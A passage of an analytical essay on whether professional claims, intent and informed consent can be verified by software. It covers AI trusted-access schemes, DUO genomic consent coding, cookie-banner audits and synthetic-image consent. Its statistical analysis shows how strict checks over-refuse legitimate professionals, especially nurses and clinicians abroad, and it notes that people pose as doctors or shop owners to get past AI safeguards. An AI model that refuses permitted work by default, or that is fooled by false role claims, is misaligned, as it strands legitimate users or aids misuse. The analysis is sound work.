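OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a simpler scheme, which gives American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists a free version of ChatGPT with medical search and help with paperwork. An applicant needs an NPI and a licence that an outside company can verify. Requiring both avoids treating the NPI as proof of a licence.

Nearly all of this can be checked mechanically. But the conditions are too narrow if the aim is to reach everyone who treats patients, because registered nurses are not among the listed professions and clinicians outside the United States can't join. The nurse in case A would fail even though nobody doubts that she is a clinician. She would lose little, since she can still use ordinary ChatGPT.

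For biological research, where misuse could be far worse, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to show its identity and the applicant's authority to act for it, and to have a research purpose consistent with its institutional mission. A vaccine institute that wants to study viruses easily meets the purpose condition, but a property company would have to explain why it wanted to study them.

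An institution's mission is a sensible proxy for purpose, but it is weak evidence of an individual user's intentions. A scientist at the vaccine institute who wanted to cause harm would have the same employer as her colleagues and make much the same requests. OpenAI's terms address this by making the organisation promise to maintain controls against insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. This leaves part of the judgement about purpose to people who know the scientist and can watch what she does.

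### When nobody has checked

Most people who tell a chatbot that they are nurses or police officers do not belong to a scheme that verifies professional status. Their own statement is the only evidence available to the model, and developers have published guidance on how it should respond to such claims.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Other requests are harmless enough to answer even if most senders have bad intentions. Claude may answer questions about maximum medication doses more freely if it has good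 evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around its safeguards.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, used a shoplifting example in 2024. The model should refuse a request for shoplifting tips but answer a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepted that a thief could pretend to own a shop, but thought this unavoidable because the information is useful to honest people. It regarded the lie as misuse by a human rather than misbehaviour by the model.

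Under both documents, a claimed occupation is evidence for the model to weigh, not a verified condition. Its strength depends on how much more often honest users make the claim than dishonest ones. If 30 per cent of honest users mention a profession and only 3 per cent of dishonest users do, the claim multiplies the odds that a user is honest by ten. Once dishonest users learn that the claim works, they will make it as often as honest users do, and it will no longer help the model distinguish between them. The model can't solve this by questioning the user because, as Abbas and Xu (2026) argue in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, correct answers show knowledge, not identity.

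A business that deploys a model is often better able than the model to check a user's professional status. A hospital, for example, can require staff to sign in and then tell the model that its users are clinicians. The model can rely on the hospital's check, although it hasn't verified anything itself.

### Limits and intentions

A distinction in Bhatia and Neuman's *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) helps to explain why purpose is hard to check. They discuss AI agents that act for a user, for instance by paying a deposit on a flat. Before the agent pays, a system can check whether the payment is within the user's budget and whether the agent may use that payment tool. Both questions have yes-or-no answers. But the system can only estimate whether the payment is what the user really wanted.

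Bhatia and Neuman give two reasons why a system can't check intent mechanically. First, nobody has a formal definition of intent that a program could use to test an action. Second, a system can later confirm whether a payment exceeded the budget, but it can't directly observe what the user wanted. Her feedback is only rough evidence, since people often approve of outcomes they didn't ask for. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report compliance with limits as a pass or fail, and intent as a separate and openly uncertain estimate.

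In the paper, "intent" means what a user wants an agent to do, whereas a professional exemption depends on why the user wants it done. The distinction between limits and intent still applies. Whether Dr Lewis's registration covers a certain category of drug is a question about limits, and whether she means to treat a patient is a question about intent. If a system checks only the limits and labels her "verified", anyone who reads the label may assume that it checked both.

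Courts regularly establish intent, and *Ruan* requires it, so Bhatia and Neuman go too far if they mean that nobody can ever do so. But a jury hears witnesses and weighs evidence over days, and even then it reaches its conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, not with certainty. This supports their view that intent is always an estimate, but it also shows that some estimates are very good.

An estimate needs a cutoff, and one proposal is to set it mainly by whether the action can be undone. A service would then be cautious about disclosing dangerous information, because disclosure can't be reversed. The proposal also includes a warning against setting the cutoff so high that the system constantly asks for confirmation, because people then learn to approve every prompt without reading it.

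### Who the check turns away

In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 requests that rely on a professional exemption, and 1 per cent of them are ill-intended. Its check passes 98 per cent of legitimate requests and 10 per cent of ill-intended ones.

| | Passed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Ill-intended | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,712 | 288 | 10,000 |

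With the check, about 0.1 per cent of the requests that pass are ill-intended, down from 1 per cent without it. But because legitimate requests are far more common, the check wrongly refuses 2.2 of them for each ill-intended request it stops. It is therefore worthwhile only if an ill-intended request does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If only one request in 10,000 were ill-intended, the same check would refuse about 222 legitimate requests for each ill-intended one it stopped.

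The 198 professionals refused are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose 9,000 of the legitimate requests come from doctors at large American hospitals, and the check refuses 0.5 per cent of them, or 45. The other 900 come from nurses, clinicians abroad, people who have recently qualified and people whose documents show a former name, and the check refuses 17 per cent of them, or 153. The overall pass rate is still 98 per cent, so a service that publishes only that figure will not notice that people in the smaller group are 34 times as likely to be refused.

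Independent security researchers face a similar problem, since they can't apply for Daybreak Red. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch, some researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. If so, other models will answer some of the 90 refused requests, while honest researchers will go without help.

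The ten bad requests that pass are likely to come from people with stolen identities or real credentials, such as a registered doctor who sells prescriptions. People who fail may also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, someone who tried seven times would have a 52 per cent chance of passing at least once.

The service could let refused applicants send other evidence, such as a letter from an employer, to a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer admits 150 of the 198 legitimate applicants and wrongly admits five of the 90 others. The service now wrongly refuses 48 requests instead of 198 and wrongly grants 15 instead of ten. Almost anyone would accept that trade-off for help with paperwork, but five more wrongly granted requests might be far too many for instructions that could help someone spread a disease.

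## Whether informed consent can be checked mechanically

Informed consent, like a doctor's purpose, is hard to check because it depends on what someone has in mind, in this case the patient. But the term also has an institutional meaning that software can handle much better. The American bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp separated the two meanings in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986).

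Informed consent can be understood in two senses. In the first, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding of it and without others substantially controlling her. In the second, she gives it when her authorisation satisfies the rules of an institution, such as a hospital or a legal system. Those rules might require a minimum age, a particular form or a witness.

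Informed authorisation and consent that satisfies institutional rules can each occur without the other. A mature 15-year-old may understand an operation and authorise it, although the hospital's rules require a parent's signature. An adult may sign the right form in front of the right witness without having read it. Faden and Beauchamp use informed authorisation as a benchmark for judging institutional rules, though they accept that the rules must also be workable.

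A machine can check ages, signatures and form numbers, which make up much of informed consent in the second sense. It can't check every requirement, because institutions often write parts of the first sense into their rules. For example, a patient's signature has no effect under English law if she lacked the mental capacity to make the decision. A machine can only examine evidence that a person understood the decision and was free from control, and can't check either directly.

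### What a record can show

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity and authorisation, which has a certain scope. Records are better evidence of some of these elements than of others.

A hospital's computer can log that a patient received version 4 of a leaflet at 9.10 and kept it open for six minutes, but it is harder to establish whether the leaflet told her enough. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician had not told her of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. A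 standard leaflet can cover the risks that matter to most people, but a log of its delivery doesn't show whether it covered those that mattered to a particular patient. In case C, the sedated patient may have known that she was opening "my medical record" without realising that it included a psychiatric admission from twenty years earlier.

Even full disclosure doesn't ensure understanding. In a systematic review for the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in clinical trials. About 76 per cent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time. Only 55 per cent could name at least one risk, 53 per cent understood what a placebo was, and 52 per cent understood that chance would determine their treatment. They found no improvement in understanding over thirty years.

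A program that treated every signature as proof that the signer understood randomisation would therefore have been wrong about nearly half of these people. The share who understood everything must have been lower, because in any one trial it can't exceed the share who understood the hardest part. Letting someone see a medical record is simpler than joining a trial, so patients may understand it better, but the review gives no reason to assume that a signature shows understanding.

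A short quiz would provide better evidence. The hospital could ask the patient who will see her file, what it contains and how she can change her mind. Software could mark multiple-choice answers exactly, but somebody would have to choose the questions and the pass mark, and a patient might pass by copying phrases from the leaflet.

Records are least able to show whether consent was voluntary. Suppose the requester in case C is the patient's nephew, and the ward's visitor log shows he was at her bedside when she signed. He may have pressured her to sign, or he may have helped her with a form she had asked for. The log doesn't show which happened, but it is a reason to ask her in private.

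A written statement that someone agreed may also be weak evidence of consent. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered contracts stating that customers of the telephone company Orange Romania had been informed and had consented to the company keeping copies of their identity documents. Sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customers signed. The Court held that such a clause did not in itself prove valid consent, and that the company had to show that customers had actively agreed. Consent in Faden and Beauchamp's second sense can therefore be invalid even when the form is complete.

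### Capacity and the sedated patient

Capacity means the ability to make the decision in question. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The Act requires everyone to assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that she doesn't. This closely resembles the line of code that accepted a signature if the patient was "not incapable", because negation as failure treats a patient as capable unless the system can prove that she isn't.

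The legal presumption that a patient has capacity works because the people dealing with her can notice reasons to doubt it. A nurse who hears her slurring her words should stop and assess her. A program that receives only her signature applies the same presumption, but nobody is in a position to rebut it. If the program also receives her drug chart, it can at least detect that her capacity is in question.

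Assessors don't always agree on whether someone has the capacity to consent to treatment. Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997) asked five doctors to judge this from videotaped interviews with older people. The doctors agreed in 98 per cent of their judgements about healthy people but in only 56 per cent of those about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.14 for the Alzheimer's group.

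Other assessors have done much better. Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers separately assess psychiatric inpatients using a structured interview, and obtained a kappa of 0.82. The two studies involved different patients and decisions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the structured interview. They do suggest that assessors who share a method can largely agree about capacity. But the method requires someone to talk to the patient, and a high kappa doesn't show that a record could replace that person's judgement.

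In case C, nobody can now interview the patient in the state she was in when she signed, but the hospital has the name of the drug, the dose and the time. It could adopt a rule that a signature doesn't count if the patient took a sedative in the previous 24 hours, and a program could apply that rule exactly. But the rule would be an imperfect proxy for incapacity, because it would reject the signature of a patient who was fully alert three hours after a sedative and accept that of a patient who had taken no sedative but was delirious from an infection.

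Yet the rule might work well for this hospital. A request from someone with no clinical role can usually wait a day, so the system can refuse it and prompt the patient for consent again once she is awake. The hospital then doesn't have to decide how much she understood under sedation. This doesn't work if she dies or never recovers, or if somebody has already read the file.

### Cookie banners

EU law requires a website to get a visitor's consent before it stores a cookie on her device, unless the cookie is strictly necessary for a service she has asked for. There are too many websites for officials to inspect by hand, so researchers have tried to find out how much of the law can be checked by software.

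In *Are Cookie Banners Indeed Compliant with the Law?* (2020), Cristiana Santos, Nataliia Bielova and Célestin Matte, a lawyer and two computer scientists, split the legal standard for consent into 22 requirements under seven headings. Consent must be prior, freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and revocable, and the request for it must be readable and accessible. For each requirement, they asked whether a program could verify it or whether verification needed a person to inspect the banner or a study of users.

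A program can detect whether a site stores an identifier before the visitor has clicked anything. A person usually has to read the banner to judge whether it gives the necessary information. Researchers have to test the wording on visitors to find out whether it is intelligible to them. Santos and her co-authors concluded that the way the web currently works makes it impossible to assess compliance with most of the 22 requirements. One reason is that a program can find a cookie in the browser but can't detect what the site does with it, so it can't establish for certain that the cookie needed consent.

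Automated audits have still found many suspected violations. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?* (2020), the same three researchers examined 1,426 websites whose banners used a common industry format. They found 141 sites that registered consent before the visitor had chosen and 27 that did so after the visitor had refused. They tested 560 of the sites more extensively and found at least one suspected violation on 54 per cent of them.

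Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) later extended automated testing to 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Their program clicked through each banner, used language processing to identify the choices on offer, and compared the visitor's choice with the cookies the site then used. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 per cent probably collected data from visitors who had refused. This finding is uncertain because the program had to estimate each cookie's purpose.

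These tools are much better at detecting invalid consent than at confirming valid consent. Consent has to meet every requirement, so one clear failure shows that it is invalid. But a site that passes all the automated tests may still have confused its visitors. Under the medical-records rule, the hospital's system can likewise safely reject a consent form that is unsigned, has expired or names a different requester, but a form that passes those checks may still come from a patient who didn't know what she was signing.

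### Coding what people agreed to

Software is best at checking the scope of consent, meaning which uses it covers. The most developed example is in genetic research. People who give DNA samples sign forms that limit how scientists may use their data. Scientists who later want the data apply to a data access committee, which compares the proposed research with the forms.

Committees can read the same words differently. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues report in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (2021) that some committees took a ban on "commercial use" to exclude companies, while others took it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever pursued them. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic data, developed the Data Use Ontology (DUO) to reduce such differences. DUO is a vocabulary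 of 25 terms with fixed codes. "Permissions" state the kind of research that participants allowed, and "modifiers" add conditions, such as ethics approval or use within one country.

DUO arranges its main permissions from broad to narrow. General research use includes health, medical or biomedical research, which in turn includes research on a specified disease. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, uses this hierarchy in its Data Use Oversight System (DUOS). In outline, the matching rule is:

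*match(r, d) if the purpose of request r is the same as, or falls under, the permission on dataset d, and r meets every modifier on d*

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) give an example of matching a data request to a dataset in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*. The dataset is coded for general research use, and the researcher has coded her request as health research. Health research falls under general research in the hierarchy of codes, so the algorithm approves the request if there are no other conditions.

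As an example of a mismatch, suppose the dataset carries the health-research code and a researcher wants to trace ancient migrations. He labels his request with the code for population origins or ancestry research. That code doesn't fall under health research, and EGA's *Data Use Ontology*, a guide from a European genetic archive, states that permission for health research excludes the study of ancestry. The algorithm therefore doesn't approve the request.

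Once the codes are in place, both results are mechanical. Choosing the codes is subsumption, which the researcher does before the algorithm starts. For example, she might be studying why a gene that causes kidney disease is common in people with West African ancestors. She could code the study as health research or ancestry research, and the result depends on which she picks.

The definitions offer the algorithm little help with such a case. Pandit and Esteves point out in *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing* that DUO expresses its conditions in ordinary prose, which software can't act on, and that DUOS compares only the positions of codes in the hierarchy. They propose attaching explicit permissions, prohibitions and duties to each code in a formal language for usage rights. A program could then check more of the conditions, but someone would still have to classify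 the kidney study.

Pandit and Esteves also object that DUO has no link to data protection law. Rahimzadeh and her co-authors see this as an advantage, because biobanks anywhere can use the codes without complicating their legal duties. Both points are fair, since a match shows that the research is within the coded consent, but not whether it is lawful.

### Translating old consent forms

Older forms have no codes, so somebody has to translate them. The phrase "no commercial use" shows what this involves. DUO has one code for datasets restricted to not-for-profit organisations, another for datasets restricted to non-commercial use, and a third that combines the two restrictions:

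| Request | Not-for-profit organisations only | Non-commercial use only | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university developing a test it plans to sell | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| A drug company doing research it will give away | Fails | Meets it | Fails |

Each code is clearer than the original phrase, but a participant who signed the consent form twenty years ago may never have thought about the difference between the codes, and the person who picks one makes that choice for her.

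Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, tried such a translation by hand, matching about 3,600 sets of restrictions from the main genetic database of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to DUO codes. One of the people in charge of DUO organised the work. The first attempt matched 91 per cent of the restrictions and left about 5 per cent unclear. Five experts on data access, most of them chairs of NIH committees, then ruled on the unclear ones, which raised the share matched to 93 per cent.

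Another 3 per cent fitted only partly. "Brain health and disease", for example, is wider than the available code for brain disease. Some of the 112 sets that didn't fit at all limited data use to research on ageing, smoking or premature birth, none of which is a disease in the catalogue DUO uses. A separate gap affects brain scans. Open Brain Consent's *DUO (Data Use Ontology) Annotation* notes that DUO has no code for a promise not to re-identify participants, which is central to all of that project's consent forms.

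The 93 per cent measures how often experts could find a suitable code, which doesn't show that participants would have chosen the same one. Lawson and Ghanaim's team acknowledge an ethical risk in reinterpreting a consent form after someone has signed it, and say the institution that collected the data should ideally confirm the codes. They suggest that NIH could follow a procedure it once used for summaries of genetic results, in which it asked institutions whether their data were sensitive and treated silence as permission for open sharing. That would be quick, but it would infer permission from the institutions rather than the participants.

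The better remedy is to put the codes into the consent form before anyone signs it. GA4GH has published model clauses for this purpose. Participants then agree to the coded scope itself, so nobody has to translate the form into codes afterwards. They may still not realise how much that scope covers.

A consent form can cover much more than the people signing it think they are agreeing to. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. Many believed it was for research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe, but the form allowed research into "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010 and paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe.

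If a coder had given that form the health-research code, DUOS would have rejected the migration study and approved the one on schizophrenia. Both decisions would have matched the form, but approving the schizophrenia study would have gone against what many donors understood they had agreed to, which neither the form nor the code recorded.

### How well the matching works

Moran Cabili and colleagues (2021) tested DUOS in *Empirical Validation of an Automated Approach to Data Use Oversight*. They were able to express the consent restrictions of 118 of 123 Broad Institute datasets (96 per cent) in DUO terms. They also put the research proposals into DUO terms, then compared the algorithm's decisions with those of the human committee. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that the two agreed on all 51 requests compared.

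This is good evidence that the matching step works, but weaker evidence about the whole process, because the researchers turned the forms and proposals into codes before the algorithm compared them. The coders and the committee may also have shared an understanding of the terms that others lack. The two roles overlap at the Broad Institute, where Lawson, in *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS*, describes himself as both a senior software product manager and vice chair of its data access committee. Even with perfect agreement on 51 requests, the true rate of disagreement on similar requests could be as high as 6 per cent.

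The NIH then ran its own trials with four of its committees. According to *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, a report from the NIH's genome institute (NHGRI), the first phase used requests the committees had already decided, and the second used new requests they were reviewing in parallel. In the second phase, DUOS and the human review matched in 95 per cent of cases.

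The NIH handles tens of thousands of requests a year. At a 95 per cent match, DUOS and the committees would disagree on 1,000 of every 20,000. NHGRI doesn't state how often DUOS would have approved a request that a committee refused, the kind of disagreement that could break a promise to participants. Committees also misread forms, so a disagreement doesn't show whether DUOS or the committee was right.

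### Why committees want to keep the decision

When GA4GH approved DUO as a standard, it predicted that algorithms would replace tedious manual work "in the vast majority of cases". Members of data access committees have been more cautious. *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 members in seven countries. They liked the idea of software that finds missing documents or verifies an applicant's identity, but all rejected full automation.

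Interviewees said that some requests don't "neatly fit into check boxes" and need time for thought. They also said that a study may be scientifically sound and within the terms of the consent but still harm a community, and that some committees include community members to raise such concerns. Before letting software decide, several interviewees also wanted to know how research participants and the public would react.

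Committee members have an interest in keeping their role, but the interviewers had little reason to exaggerate the opposition, since they had helped to develop standards for these committees and one of them worked on DUOS. The worry about communities is the strongest of the reasons because better coding wouldn't remove it. Individual consent can't establish that research is harmless to people who never consented. This supports adding a further check, but it isn't evidence that software misjudges the scope of consent.

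*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 35 committee members. Of these, 29 per cent were interested in automatic decisions without human review for datasets open to general research, but only 14 per cent were interested for datasets limited to a particular disease. Of the committees surveyed, 63 per cent often or always went back to the original consent form when they assessed a request, which suggests that they don't regard a summary of its terms as enough and helps to explain their caution about automation.

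The members' preference for starting with general research makes sense, because a broad permission leaves little for the algorithm to get wrong. The DUOS team plans to automate in the same order, from the least restrictive datasets to the most. But researchers who make consent easier to check by broadening it may leave participants with a vaguer idea of what they have authorised, because a form that permits any research gives less detail about what will happen to their data.

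For now, people make the decisions about data access at the NIH. Researchers can use DUOS to apply for data in AnVIL, the genome institute's online repository, and the DUOS algorithm proposes an answer to the committee. A Federal Register notice (2026) still describes an NIH committee reviewing and approving data access requests. Under an NIH guidebook, such committees are the standard body for reviewing research use from November 2025.

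### Images of real people

Consent also determines whether someone may make a realistic sexual image of a real person. From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans AI-made intimate imagery of people who haven't agreed to it. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing and publicly sharing manipulated sexual images of a person "without that person's consent" if this is likely to cause them serious harm.

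The directive makes the absence of consent part of the definition of the crime, rather than making consent an exception introduced by "unless". It doesn't prescribe a form, a register or a minimum amount of information, so courts will have to decide what counts as consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defined "informed consent" only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 goes further and defines consent to publishing an intimate image as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. That is close to Faden and Beauchamp's first sense of informed consent, and no database contains a field that could establish that such consent was given.

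Companies that make synthetic versions of real people keep records of consent. Microsoft's Azure cloud service lets a business create a talking avatar from recordings of a real person. The business must supply a video in which that person states her name and the name of the business, and says she knows it will use recordings of her image and voice to create a synthetic version of her. For synthetic voices, Microsoft also uses software to compare the speaker in the statement with the speaker in the other recordings.

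A recorded statement of consent is much better evidence than a ticked box because it connects a particular person to a particular business, and a stranger can't produce it just by typing the person's name. But someone who already has a good imitation of the person's voice might use it to fake both the statement and the recordings it is compared with, and the two would match. An employee may read the statement because she fears for her job. The statement also doesn't specify what the avatar will do, so if a woman agrees to present safety videos, her avatar may be used to sell loans.

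A business could add codes for permitted uses to a consent record, similar to the Data Use Ontology (DUO) codes for genetic data. The record might allow training videos and exclude advertising, politics and anything intimate. A program could then refuse any request that carried an excluded code, but it would have to classify requests that weren't labelled honestly. A picture of a woman in a swimming costume might be a holiday advertisement or a sexual image, depending on the pose and the caption.

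A general image generator usually has no record of consent from the person in an uploaded photograph. Its maker can treat the missing record as a refusal, which is negation as failure again, or block all intimate images of real people regardless of consent. The second policy is over-inclusive because it also stops an adult performer from making pictures of herself. She loses one tool, but wrongly accepting a claim of consent could put a sexual image of someone else on the internet that she can never fully remove. This policy removes the need to check consent, but the software still has to recognise whether an image is intimate and whether the person in it is real.
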